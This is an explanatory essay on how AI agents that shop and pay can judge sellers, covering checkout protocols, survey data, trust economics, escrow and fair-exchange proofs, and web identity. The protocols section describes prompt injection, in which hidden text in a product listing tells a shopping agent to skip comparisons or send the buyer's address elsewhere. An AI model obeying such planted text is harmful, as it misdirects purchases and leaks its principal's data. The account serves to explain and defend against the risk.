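# How AI agents can trust the parties they buy from, pay and work with

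## How an AI agent deals with an outside party

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which software acts for at least one side. Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, defined it in their September 2026 paper *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce* as the use of AI agents to make or facilitate payments between a consumer and a merchant. According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), the definition ranges from a product search that ends with the customer's approval to a purchase made on a single instruction, with no later check by the customer. Such software can also order for a business.

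An AI agent here is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as ordering or paying, to pursue a goal someone has set for it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The outside person, firm or agent it makes a deal with is the counterparty. The agent also uses services, which are software or data from outside suppliers, such as a search index, a tool or a payment provider. A service is usually not a party to the deal, but a faulty one can spoil it as badly as a dishonest seller can.

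*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, distinguishes four levels of how much an agent does alone. At level 0 the agent only advises. At level 1 it carries out types of transaction that people have approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2 it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review. At level 3 people set only the goals and constraints.

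### A purchase in six steps

A household might tell its agent to buy a particular branded handbag, which a web shop lists at £275. The agent must then find a seller, choose an offer, agree terms, pay, receive the goods and, if something goes wrong, dispute the result.

To find the bag, the agent reads search results, product listings and sometimes catalogues that shops send straight to the company behind the agent. Sellers write most of this material. OpenAI's shopping system, for instance, lets merchants feed their catalogues and promotions directly into ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026). The sellers an agent sees depend heavily on the search service. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites an analysis of toy recommendations in which Amazon's Alexa for Shopping showed 177 brands, nearly all from Amazon's own store, while ChatGPT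 recommended 24 retailers and Google's AI Mode 37. The household's agent therefore trusts that the listing comes from a real shop, although a fake shop can publish the same photograph and price, and that the index has not left out better offers.

To choose a product, the agent compares descriptions, photographs, prices, ratings and reviews. The seller supplies the first three, and customers, or people posing as customers, supply the rest. Sellers have begun to produce material with AI systems in mind. CNA's *UK's John Lewis looks to harness AI agent shopping in 'difficult economy'* reports that the British department-store group opened a studio in its Oxford Street store in September 2026, where influencers can record content every day to create the online buzz that AI systems draw on. This isn't dishonest, but some of the apparently independent talk about a product may exist because its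 seller arranged it. The agent's provider may also have a stake in the choice. The six banks warn, in InfoCom's summary, that some products could be ranked higher because they bring the provider higher commissions or lower running costs, at the customer's expense. At this step, the agent trusts that the bag matches its description, that the reviewers bought it, and that nobody has paid for its place in the ranking.

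Next the agent puts the bag in a basket, and the shop supplies a total, a delivery date and a returns policy. According to VentureBeat, in the first version of checkout inside ChatGPT, the merchant's own systems handled the order, payment and fulfilment, while ChatGPT passed information between buyer and merchant. By accepting, the agent commits the household to the shop's terms. It can read those terms, but it can't tell from the page whether the shop will honour them or has any right to sell that brand's goods.

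Payment has probably had the most engineering work. A current example is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it works. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. This deals with the theft of card details, a danger the six banks had raised. Their concerns, listed in The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, include agents that ask customers for card details and type them into websites. A token does much less to protect the user from a dishonest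 shop, because the shop still specifies the amount and the payee, and the token by itself works whether or not the shop is honest.

The agent's only evidence of the delivery is a status message and a tracking number from the shop and the carrier. It cannot inspect the leather or the stitching. Until someone in the household opens the box, the agent's record of a completed purchase depends largely on information from the shop, which has already been paid.

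If the bag is a copy or never comes, the agent can read the returns policy and write to customer service (which may itself be a chatbot), but the shop controls both. Constantin notes that this is also true under ChatGPT Wallet, though buyers keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. Those protections matter because the seller did not write them, but it is unsettled how well they fit purchases by agents. In a paper quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks complain of unclear liability and of dispute processes that leave out some of the relevant parties.

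The steps are the same when a company's agent places a first order with a supplier that nobody at the company knows, but the documents differ, and the agent may well pay by bank transfer instead of by card.

| Step | What the company's agent reads | Who wrote it | What the agent takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A website, an entry in a trade directory | The supplier; the directory's operator, perhaps from a form the supplier filled in | That a working business stands behind the entry |
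| Choose | A catalogue, quality certificates, customer references | Mostly the supplier, or people it put forward | That the certificates are genuine and the references independent |
| Agree | A quotation, a contract, messages from a salesperson or another agent | The supplier's side | That whoever accepts the order can bind the firm |
| Pay | An invoice with bank details | Whoever sent the invoice | That the account belongs to the supplier |
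| Receive | A dispatch notice, a delivery note | The supplier, then the carrier | That the crates hold what the note lists |
| Dispute | The contract, the supplier's replies | Largely the supplier | That the supplier still exists and can pay |

In both examples, most of what the agent reads comes from the party whose honesty is in question. The exceptions are a genuine review, a carrier's scan, a certificate that its issuer will confirm, and the rules of a card network. The agent has to know which of these it is looking at.

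### The protocols, and prompt injection

Several protocols, which are shared rules for how programs exchange messages, now cover parts of this sequence:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources.
- Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents, including agents from different makers.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google introduced in January 2026, handle shopping, from product information to checkout.
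- The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, handles payment authority, using signed records called mandates that tie a purchase to what the principal allowed.
- x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, handles payment inside web requests: a server answers a request with its price, and the agent pays and asks again.

The acronyms are easy to confuse. Mao and colleagues, for example, use "ACP" for a different system, the Agent Commerce Protocol of a blockchain project called Virtuals. They also found that the field was immature in early 2026, when x402 had early adopters but no formal standard and AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation. Even a mature protocol doesn't ensure that a message is true. It can standardize the message's form, and some protocols can establish who sent or approved it, but a product feed can still contain a false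 description of a handbag.

Text from an outside party can give an agent false beliefs or, worse, change what the agent is trying to do. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the contents of a web page in the same form, and it has no fully dependable way to tell which words carry authority. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. A line in the handbag's description, hidden from human visitors, might tell shopping agents to skip the comparison with other shops or to send the household's address somewhere else. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's software, only to a page, a review or a tool's output that the agent will read. Mao and colleagues stress that the damage can spread from the model's reasoning to unauthorised transactions, which nobody can reverse in some payment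 systems. They add that autonomous payment is an old research topic, but that its combination with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks in natural language is new.

### How much people had handed over by late 2026

People were much more willing to let AI help with the early steps of a purchase than the later ones. The most detailed figures come from PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which Visa Acceptance Solutions, a Visa company, commissioned. It surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in early 2026. Of the online shoppers, 48% had used AI to research their most recent purchase. While 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, only 35% would give it access to their saved payment credentials, and 6% would give it full autonomy.

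The study's sponsor sells payment services to merchants, and its more hopeful headline should be read with some caution. The study reports that 61% of consumers are ready to let agents make purchases today, given the right safeguards and benefits. But the most popular single condition, a 24-hour cancellation window, persuaded only 22%. Answers also varied widely by country, with 31% of Americans saying they would never allow autonomous ordering, compared with 9% of people in the Emirates.

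Most other surveys had similar results. In September 2026 PYMNTS published figures from its own research arm, naming no outside sponsor, in which 50% of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with the help of AI and 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay. LBC's *Shopping with AI leads to more sales than by traditional online searches* reported in May 2026 that 37% of British consumers had used an AI assistant for online shopping, most commonly for research, according to polling for the software company Adobe. An undated survey of British and American consumers by the payment firm Checkout.com is the exception. According to FF News, 72% of millennials in that survey said they were comfortable allowing an agent to make purchases for them, compared with one in four people aged 55 and over. The gap between this survey and the others may be partly because it is easier to be comfortable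 with the idea than to hand over a stored card.

Retailers' own figures are smaller. John Lewis said in September 2026 that searches from AI agents had risen to 2.5%, from 0.3% a year earlier, according to CNA. It is unclear what the percentage measures, because The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (2026) describes it as the share of customers who used tools like ChatGPT to search for products. On either reading, the figure is growing quickly from a low base and measures searches rather than purchases.

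In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy products inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT*, American users could at first buy single items from Etsy sellers, and more than a million Shopify merchants were due to follow. Walmart joined in November with about 200,000 products. Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that Walmart ended its pilot in March 2026, after purchases inside the chat had converted at roughly a third of the rate of visits to its own website. That same month, OpenAI withdrew the feature, focused ChatGPT on product discovery and left merchants to run their own checkouts.

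Accounts of why ChatGPT's Instant Checkout failed differ. OpenAI cited a lack of flexibility. Fortune (2026) mentions errors and the fee merchants had to pay. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* concludes that shoppers were not ready to hand over the checkout, but it also quotes a Walmart executive, Daniel Danker, who said customers feared that buying item by item would bring them five boxes instead of one. That concern is about having to buy items separately, which makes the episode weaker evidence of distrust than it first appears. In-chat buying has also not struggled everywhere. The Chinese payment service Alipay claims to have handled more than 120 million transactions in one week through its AI payment product.

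OpenAI returned to payments within months. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with Visa that would let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. The companies said it could eventually also cover business invoices and coding agents that buy computing services, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet followed in November, only for American Pro subscribers. The user approves every purchase, so an agent using the wallet does not meet Mao and colleagues' definition of an autonomous financial agent, which must work without approval of each transaction. OpenAI expects that users will eventually set limits on spending, categories or periods and leave the purchases to the agent.

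Some sellers refuse to deal with AI agents. Constantin reports that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would block them from booking tickets. Other sites may turn agents away by accident, because fraud systems can flag a legitimate agent's order as fraudulent. In the survey for Visa, only 23% of merchants could clearly tell AI-driven traffic from human visitors.

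## What trust is, and why an agent cannot verify everything itself

The household's agent has found the £275 handbag at a web shop that nobody in the house has heard of. A shop they have used before sells the same bag for £315. The agent now has to decide whether to buy from the cheaper shop, and almost everything it has read about that shop came from the shop itself. Most people would call this deciding whether to trust the seller, but "trust" covers several attitudes, and software is capable of only some of them.

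### Trust, reliance, verification and assurance

To rely on something is to act in a way that turns out badly if it fails. A commuter relies on a bridge, and an agent relies on its search index. In her essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting a person involves more than relying on them, because trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk to tell the time. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. For Baier, someone who trusts accepts being vulnerable to another person's ill will, or lack of good will, without expecting either.

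In "Can We Trust Trust?" (1988), the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a level of subjective probability, with no requirement of good will. It is how likely one party thinks another is to do a particular thing, when the first party can't monitor the action in time (or ever) and what it should do itself depends on whether the other acts. The political scientist Russell Hardin was more interested in the grounds for such a belief. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), A trusts B to do something because A thinks B has his own reasons to take A's interests seriously, usually because B wants the relationship to continue. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". A florist who hopes for next year's anniversary order has a much stronger reason of this kind than a stallholder in an airport.

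Verification means checking the fact itself, so that the other side's honesty no longer matters. *Fair Exchange*, a 2003 survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner of protocols for swapping electronic goods, gives the example of a widely used software package. The buyer computes a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with a public reference value. But the buyer is then relying on whoever published that value. This is third-party assurance, in which an outsider has done the checking or promises to pay if things go wrong, and the buyer relies on the outsider instead of the seller. Much of what businesses call verification is assurance. For example, a purchasing agent that "verifies" a supplier's quality certificate has confirmed that an inspector signed it, but has not inspected the factory.

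An AI agent can rely on things and verify some of them. Gambetta's definition of trust fits an agent fairly well, since an agent can estimate how likely a shop is to deliver and act on the estimate, and the definition doesn't require feelings. Baier's notion is harder to apply, because a dishonest shopkeeper betrays the household rather than the program that placed the order. When an AI agent also represents the seller, the good will that matters is that of the people who run that agent.

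Hardin's notion of trust only partly fits AI agents. A buying agent can reason about what a shop's owner stands to gain from honesty, but the shop's software has no interest of its own in keeping a customer. Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law* that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to act under a principal's control and cannot be disciplined with financial or criminal penalties. A buying agent therefore has to judge a selling agent's honesty largely by judging its operator, who can lose money or customers, or go to prison. Likewise, if the household's own agent favours products that earn its provider a commission, the conflict of interest is the provider's.

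### How sure the agent has to be

Gambetta's notion turns the handbag into a question about a number. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), treated the decision to trust as a bet. Let *p* be the probability that the other party is honest, *G* the gain from an honest deal and *L* the loss from a dishonest one. The expected result of dealing is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*, or equivalently:

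*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

For the handbag, *G* is the £40 saved by not going to the familiar shop, and *L* is the £275 that the household loses if no bag comes or the bag is worthless. The agent should buy only if *p* exceeds 275/315, or about 0.87. This threshold is high because the agent is risking almost seven times what it can gain. On average, the purchase gains £24.25 if *p* is 0.95 and loses £23 if *p* is 0.80.

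| Deal | *G* | *L* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handbag at £275 instead of £315 | £40 | £275 | 0.87 |
| The same handbag at £165 | £150 | £165 | 0.52 |
| Machine parts from a new supplier, £20,000 paid in advance to save £1,000 | £1,000 | £20,000 | 0.95 |
| One request for data that costs 1p and is worth 3p | 2p | 1p | 0.33 |

An agent that held *p* fixed would misjudge the £165 handbag. A deeper discount lowers the required probability, so the agent would find the most suspicious offers the most attractive. Because the discount is evidence about the seller, *p* has to fall with the price. The formula also simplifies by treating a pound lost as exactly as bad as a pound gained is good. *L* can be more than the price, because a fake shop also gets the household's name and address, while a dependable refund would make *L* smaller.

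Coleman's condition also shows how strong the agent's evidence must be. If one in five unfamiliar shops offering this bag at this price is fraudulent, the odds that a shop is honest are 4 to 1, but the agent needs odds of 275 to 40, or about 6.9 to 1. Suppose 95% of honest shops have polished product photographs, and 90% of fraudulent ones do too. Seeing them raises the odds only to about 4.2 to 1, which isn't enough. If the agent finds something that 80% of honest shops have and only 10% of fraudulent ones can get, the odds rise to 32 to 1, and it can buy. These percentages are invented, but the value of any evidence depends on how much more often honest parties have it than dishonest ones.

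### Lemons and signals

Fraudulent sellers also hurt honest ones. In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But buyers can't see the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the better cars stop selling and the average quality drops again. The same thing happens at any price above zero, so nobody trades.

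The total collapse depends on the numbers Akerlof chose. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what their owners did, trade would survive, though honest owners of good cars would still get a poor price. Akerlof also listed institutions that keep such markets working, including guarantees, brand names and licences. But the mechanism applies quite directly to shopping agents. A shop that stocks real bags has higher costs than one that ships copies or nothing, so an agent that can't tell them apart and sorts by price will keep choosing the dishonest shop.

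Honest sellers therefore want to show that they are honest, and the economist Michael Spence worked out when they can. In his "Job Market Signaling" (1973), employers can see workers' education but not their ability. In the simplest example, education doesn't make anyone more productive, and employers pay 2 to workers with enough of it and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. If employers require 1.5 units, an able worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1, while a less able worker would have to spend 1.5, so only able workers get the education and employers can tell the two groups apart. If employers required only 0.8 units, both groups would get them, and employers couldn't use education to distinguish between them.

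A signal is informative only if it costs impostors so much more than honest parties that impostors don't find it worth sending. An expensive website doesn't qualify, because it costs a crook the same as anyone else. A deposit is better. Suppose a marketplace makes each shop put down £10,000, which the shop loses if an arbiter finds that it sold fakes. An honest shop with a 1% chance of a wrong verdict expects to lose £100, while a counterfeiter with a 60% chance of a correct verdict expects to lose £6,000 and will stay away unless it can make more than that before anyone catches it. Signals can also stop being informative. Fluent, specific, patient replies to a customer's questions used to take a seller's time, but a language model now produces them for almost nothing.

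*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (2025), which compares the protocols AI agents use with each other, distinguishes six bases for trust: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A brief is roughly what others call a credential, a statement about a party that someone else can check. The table applies Spence's test to each basis.

| Basis | Example | Why a cheat would find it harder to produce | What can still go wrong |
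|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The shop's page calls the bag genuine | It usually isn't harder | Anyone can write it |
| Brief | The brand's signed statement that the shop may sell its bags | The cheat has to fool or bribe the issuer | The issuer is careless, or the statement is out of date |
| Proof | A matching hash, or a hardware report of which program ran | Forging it means breaking the cryptography or the hardware | It establishes a narrow fact, often not the one the buyer cares about |
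| Stake | A deposit that the shop loses after an adverse ruling | The cheat expects to lose the deposit | The deposit is too small, or the arbiter is bad |
| Reputation | Years of ratings by past buyers | The cheat has to trade honestly first, or fake the history | The ratings are false, or the seller cashes in a good name |
| Constraint | A cap on what the agent can spend | It says nothing about the shop | A cheat can take everything below the cap |

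Constraints are unusual because they lower *L* in Coleman's formula without changing *p*. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes a payment design in which a program on a blockchain holds the user's money and lets the agent spend, for example, up to $10 a day on cloud services. The design's checks establish who is paying and with what permission, so the user still has to trust the provider, although Acharya calls the system fully trustless. A fraudulent cloud provider that got onto the approved list could collect $10 every day and deliver nothing.

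### The argument for evidence from outside

These pieces add up to an argument about what an agent should go by when it deals with strangers:

1. The counterparty performs after the agent has committed itself, or performs in ways the agent can't observe.
2. What the agent can see beforehand is mostly material that the counterparty can write.
3. Checking costs money and time.
4. Some losses cannot be undone.
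5. Therefore the agent must rely on evidence that its counterparty does not control.

Online, the counterparty normally performs last. A shop ships the goods once the payment clears. In the x402 protocol, an intermediary settles the payment before the server returns what the agent paid for, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes. *A402* (2026), which proposes a safer version, points out that a provider can therefore keep the money and withhold the result, but that a provider who starts work before the payment is final may never get the money. One side has to go first, and business buyers often make the seller do it by paying thirty days after delivery. Those buyers don't have to rely on the seller to perform after being paid. Paying late helps much less with qualities that a buyer can't see even after delivery. For example, a household could use a good copy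 of the handbag for years without noticing.

Some of the material an agent reads doesn't come from the seller, such as a carrier's scan. An agent can also sometimes test digital goods, but Pagnia and colleagues describe how a seller can defeat such a test. A buyer who wants a text on some subject writes a small program to check it for the right keywords. The seller, who is allowed to inspect the program to make sure it is harmless, then puts together a worthless text that contains the keywords and passes the test. Sellers who know what shopping agents look for can write product pages the same way. A cleverer agent would catch more of these sellers, but it still couldn't detect facts that left no trace on the page.

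The most an agent should pay for checks depends on the deal, and for the handbag it is about £35. Suppose an expert could tell the agent for certain whether the shop is honest. If the agent would otherwise have stayed away, the expert's answer is worth *pG*, because the agent can then make the £40 saving whenever the shop is honest. If the agent would have bought anyway, the answer is worth (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss it avoids. The two values are equal at Coleman's threshold, where the agent is most unsure what to do, and there they come to *GL*/(*G* + *L*), which gives the £35. No check on this shop can be worth more than that, however good it is and whatever the agent believed beforehand, so having someone visit the warehouse would cost too much.

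A computer can confirm a signature or a hash almost for free, but for most goods the difficulty starts with describing what to check. Pagnia and colleagues note that an accurate check needs a complete and formal description of the item, which is often impossible to write and usually expensive, and that a promise like "high performance" is too vague to test. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that agents make it cheaper to find sellers and agree terms but add costs of verification and oversight, so they are worth having only if total transaction costs fall. An outside party can lower the cost of verification by inspecting a warehouse once and sharing the result with many buyers.

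Whether a loss can be undone depends on the means of payment. Card issuers can reverse a payment for a few weeks, while payments on a blockchain are generally final. Pagnia and colleagues derive a rule about who should go first: if a third party can revoke one of the two items, its owner should send it first, since the third party can take it back if nothing comes in return. By this rule, it is fairly reasonable to pay an unfamiliar shop in advance by card, but not in cryptocurrency. The premise is only that some losses are final, which is hard to dispute, since a dishonest party can't be made to forget an address. Card payments are not much of a counterexample to the conclusion, since the bank that reverses them is an outside party that the seller doesn't control.

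An agent doesn't have to rely on outside evidence if it is willing to turn the deal down, or if so little is at stake that the ordinary rate of honesty among sellers is enough. It can also use a document from the other side if a dishonest counterparty would have found it hard or expensive to produce the same one. For example, a warranty that a court will enforce is good evidence even though the seller writes it, because it costs a seller of fakes far more than it costs an honest seller.

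### Escrow, atomic exchange and smart contracts

Engineers object that an agent needs evidence about its counterparty only because the counterparty could take the money without delivering, so a deal that made this impossible would remove the need. The oldest version of this idea is escrow, in which someone holds the buyer's payment and passes it on when the goods arrive. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and release money by its own rules, so there is no human escrow agent who could steal it.

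The idea works very well for some exchanges. Suppose Alice wants to swap one cryptocurrency for another that Bob owns. She picks a secret number, publishes its hash, and locks up her coins so Bob can collect them by showing the secret within two days; otherwise she gets them back. Bob locks up his own coins behind the same hash, with a one-day limit. To collect Bob's coins, Alice has to reveal the secret on the blockchain, and Bob can then use it to collect hers. If she never reveals it, both get their coins back. *DEXO* (2025) describes such swaps as atomic, meaning that either both sides receive the other's coins or neither does, with no trusted third party. Alice and Bob don't need to know each other's names or whether the other is honest, though Bob does have to stay online long enough to use the secret.

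Digital files can be sold in a similar way. In FairSwap, a protocol by Stefan Dziembowski, Lisa Eckey and Sebastian Faust, the seller sends the encrypted file and reveals the key on the blockchain, and a smart contract settles the dispute if the buyer complains, according to *FileBounty* (2020). *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) uses deposits from both sides instead. As *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) describes it, the seller publishes the file's hash and puts down a deposit, and the buyer puts down the price plus a deposit of the same size. If the buyer rejects the file, the contract computes the hash again and compares it with the published one. With large enough deposits, honesty is the best strategy for both. But a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the seller committed to, so the file may still be worthless unless the buyer already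 had the right hash from another source.

A fair exchange protocol should let two honest parties complete their swap, always end for a party that follows it, and never let a cheat get the other party's item without giving up his own. No protocol can do all three without a third party. Pagnia and colleagues credit the 1980 proof to Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi. Suppose such a protocol exists, and A and B send messages back and forth until both have what they want. In some round, A first has enough to put together B's item. B doesn't trust A, so B will take part in that round only if B already got enough to put together A's item in an earlier one. But then B could have stopped after that earlier round with A's item while A was still waiting for B's, so the protocol isn't fair.

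Pagnia and Gärtner gave the result its best-known form in a 1999 report, *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party*. They connected it to consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on a value. No protocol can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange needs a process that everyone trusts beforehand, even in networks where messages arrive on time.

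The result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't rule out arrangements in which a party could cheat but would gain nothing by it. Sandholm and Wang (2002), in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, studied such arrangements, including reputation, and found that whether safe exchange is possible depends partly on how much a party loses by defecting and what escrow costs. A third party also doesn't have to take part in every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for swapping digital signatures, in which the third party steps in only if someone cheats or crashes.

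Alice and Bob's swap doesn't contradict the proof, because they both rely on the blockchain. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) says that such schemes get around the impossibility because both parties share a trusted infrastructure, and *FileBounty* says that people now generally regard smart contracts as trusted third parties. It is still safer to depend on a program that many computers run than on one company, as *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) argues. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, recalls that hackers have emptied the escrow accounts of several darknet markets, and that the operators of others left with the money. Smart contracts have different risks, and Gong lists errors in the code, loss or theft of keys, and bad data from outside.

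Bad data from outside the blockchain is the most serious problem for the handbag purchase. A smart contract can detect events on its blockchain, but not the delivery of a handbag by van. Schwartzbach writes that no computer program can rigorously determine whether a physical item has reached the buyer. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) shows the same problem in its proof that an escrow contract is correct. The contract pays the seller when the buyer confirms receipt, but a buyer who has the goods can withhold confirmation, so the proof has to assume that both parties follow the protocol to the end.

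The usual remedy is an oracle, a service that feeds facts from the outside world into a smart contract. A carrier's computer might report that the parcel was delivered, but this doesn't show what was inside, and the contract now depends on the carrier. *Patterns for Blockchain-Based Payment Applications* (2021) notes that a centralised oracle is itself a single trusted third party. *A General and Configurable Framework for Blockchain-based Marketplaces* (2021) suggests that escrow's role in delivering physical goods may be impossible to move onto a blockchain.

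Schwartzbach's own design accepts that disputes need an arbiter, and works out how good the arbiter has to be. The buyer puts the price *x* into the contract, and the seller ships the item. If it doesn't arrive, the buyer opens a dispute by adding a wager of size λ. The seller can give in, in which case the buyer gets everything back, or can add a wager of the same size and go to the arbiter. The winner receives *x* + λ and the loser nothing, and the remaining λ pays the arbiter. Let γ be the probability that the arbiter decides wrongly. A dishonest seller must find it better to give in than to fight, which requires a large enough wager, and an honest seller must find it better to fight than to give in, which requires that the wager not be too large. Together, the two conditions are:

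*x*γ/(1 − γ) < λ < *x*(1 − γ)/γ

For the £275 handbag and an arbiter who is wrong one time in ten, any wager between about £31 and £2,475 will do. If the arbiter is wrong four times in ten, the range shrinks to between £183 and £412.50. At five in ten it disappears, so an arbiter who does no better than a coin toss can't support this scheme. (Schwartzbach shows that a coin toss is enough under a weaker definition of security.)

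This result is clever, but the buyer and seller still have to trust outsiders. Both must believe that the arbiter is right more often than not, and the arbiter needs evidence, such as photographs of the bag or an expert's opinion. AI agents in particular face another risk. If the buyer's software crashes, the contract treats the goods as delivered, so an agent that goes offline at the wrong moment loses the money.

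Services that run on a computer fall between a coin and a handbag in how easily an agent can verify them. *A402* proposes running the provider's work inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which program it ran, and making the payment final only if the work was done correctly and the result delivered. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose keeping the money in escrow until the agent doing the work supplies evidence, such as a certificate from trusted hardware or a cryptographic record of what a website sent. These schemes protect the buyer from paying a provider that returns nothing. But Acharya, who also uses trusted hardware, acknowledges that it requires trusting the manufacturer. The evidence can also fail to show that the buyer got what it paid for. *TessPay* gives an order receipt as an example of the proof required for an online purchase,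 but a shop selling counterfeits issues receipts too.

So the objection is right about exchanges that take place entirely on a blockchain, and nearly right about files and computations for which the buyer can state exactly what counts as correct. In those cases an agent can deal with a complete stranger. When an agent buys a handbag, machine parts or a market report that is supposed to be insightful, escrow can stop the seller from taking the money immediately, but someone the seller doesn't control still has to judge whether he delivered what he promised.

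The objectors also have a point about very small payments, though the reason has little to do with cryptography. An agent that pays 1p for data worth 3p comes out ahead as long as more than a third of sellers are honest, and it can drop a seller after one bad answer. Goenka and colleagues criticise x402 for taking payment before delivery but accept that it is efficient for low-stakes requests. However, an agent that makes 100,000 such requests in a day spends £1,000, and a cheat who can open new accounts faster than the agent drops them could collect a good part of it.

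## Identity: knowing who is on the other side

Ratings, deposits and a brand's list of approved shops are evidence about a particular firm, so they help the household's agent only if that firm is at the other end of the connection. A crook who copies the pages of a well-rated shop can pass off the shop's ratings as his own. This is impersonation, which means presenting oneself as another party to receive the trust that party has earned.

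An agent that wants to know who it is dealing with has four questions to answer:

1. Control: does this party control this identifier, such as a web address or a cryptographic key?
2. Name: does the identifier belong to the firm the agent is looking for?
3. Entitlement: is that firm real, and may it sell these goods?
4. Honesty: will it do what it promises?

Authentication shows only that a seller controls a particular credential, such as a cryptographic key. The seller is legitimate if it is who it claims to be and is entitled to make the sale. Nobody can prove in advance that a seller will act honestly, so the agent has to judge by the seller's record and by what the seller stands to lose by cheating.

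Proof that someone controls a web address doesn't show that the address belongs to the brand a buyer is looking for. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that a company called Podqi asked AI tools where to buy clothes from Stussy, a streetwear brand. Perplexity, an AI search service, recommended us-stussy.com, which it described as the brand's official website and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items." That address leads to a fake store, and the brand's real address is stussy.com. Whoever runs the fake store could prove that they control us-stussy.com, but that proof wouldn't have corrected Perplexity's mistake, which was linking the address to Stussy.

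Suppose an agent is 99.99% sure about control, 90% sure that the address belongs to the right firm, and 98% sure about each of entitlement and honesty, each time assuming that the earlier answers were right. If any wrong answer means losing the money, these probabilities multiply to give a probability of about 0.86 that the deal is sound, just short of the 0.87 required for the £275 handbag. Perfect cryptography would barely change this, but raising the certainty about the firm from 90% to 99% would increase the result to 0.95.

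### What a web certificate proves

When an agent opens a shop's page over an encrypted connection, its software checks the shop's certificate. To get one, the shop's owner creates a private key that stays on the server and a matching public key that anyone may see. The owner then asks a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems recognise, to certify that the public key belongs to the shop's web address. The authority typically checks that the owner controls the domain by having them place a random code on the site or in the domain's records. It then signs a certificate containing the address, the public key and an expiry date.

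Each time the agent connects, the server sends this certificate and signs fresh data with its private key. The agent's software verifies the authority's signature, compares the address in the certificate with the one it asked for, and uses the public key to check the server's signature. If all three checks pass, the server holds a key certified for that address, and nobody in between can read or alter the messages.

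Whoever registered us-stussy.com could get a free certificate for it within minutes. Because nearly all real shops and nearly all fake ones have certificates, finding one hardly changes the odds that a shop is honest. A missing certificate would be a bad sign, but few fake shops lack one.

Some authorities also sell a more expensive certificate, for which they check that a company legally exists. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got such a certificate for it. Most people who saw that name would have thought of the payment company Stripe, which is incorporated in Delaware. The authority had correctly confirmed that Carroll's company existed, but two American states can each register a company under the same name. The main browsers stopped displaying these company names prominently in 2019.

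### Signed agent cards

An agent that contacts another through the A2A protocol usually starts with the other agent's card, a file that lists its name, operator, skills, request address and accepted login methods. The card is normally at a standard location on the operator's domain. The operator can sign the card using software that puts the contents in a fixed order, signs the result with a private key, and attaches the signature with a pointer to the matching public key. The agent that receives the card puts the contents in the same order and checks the signature.

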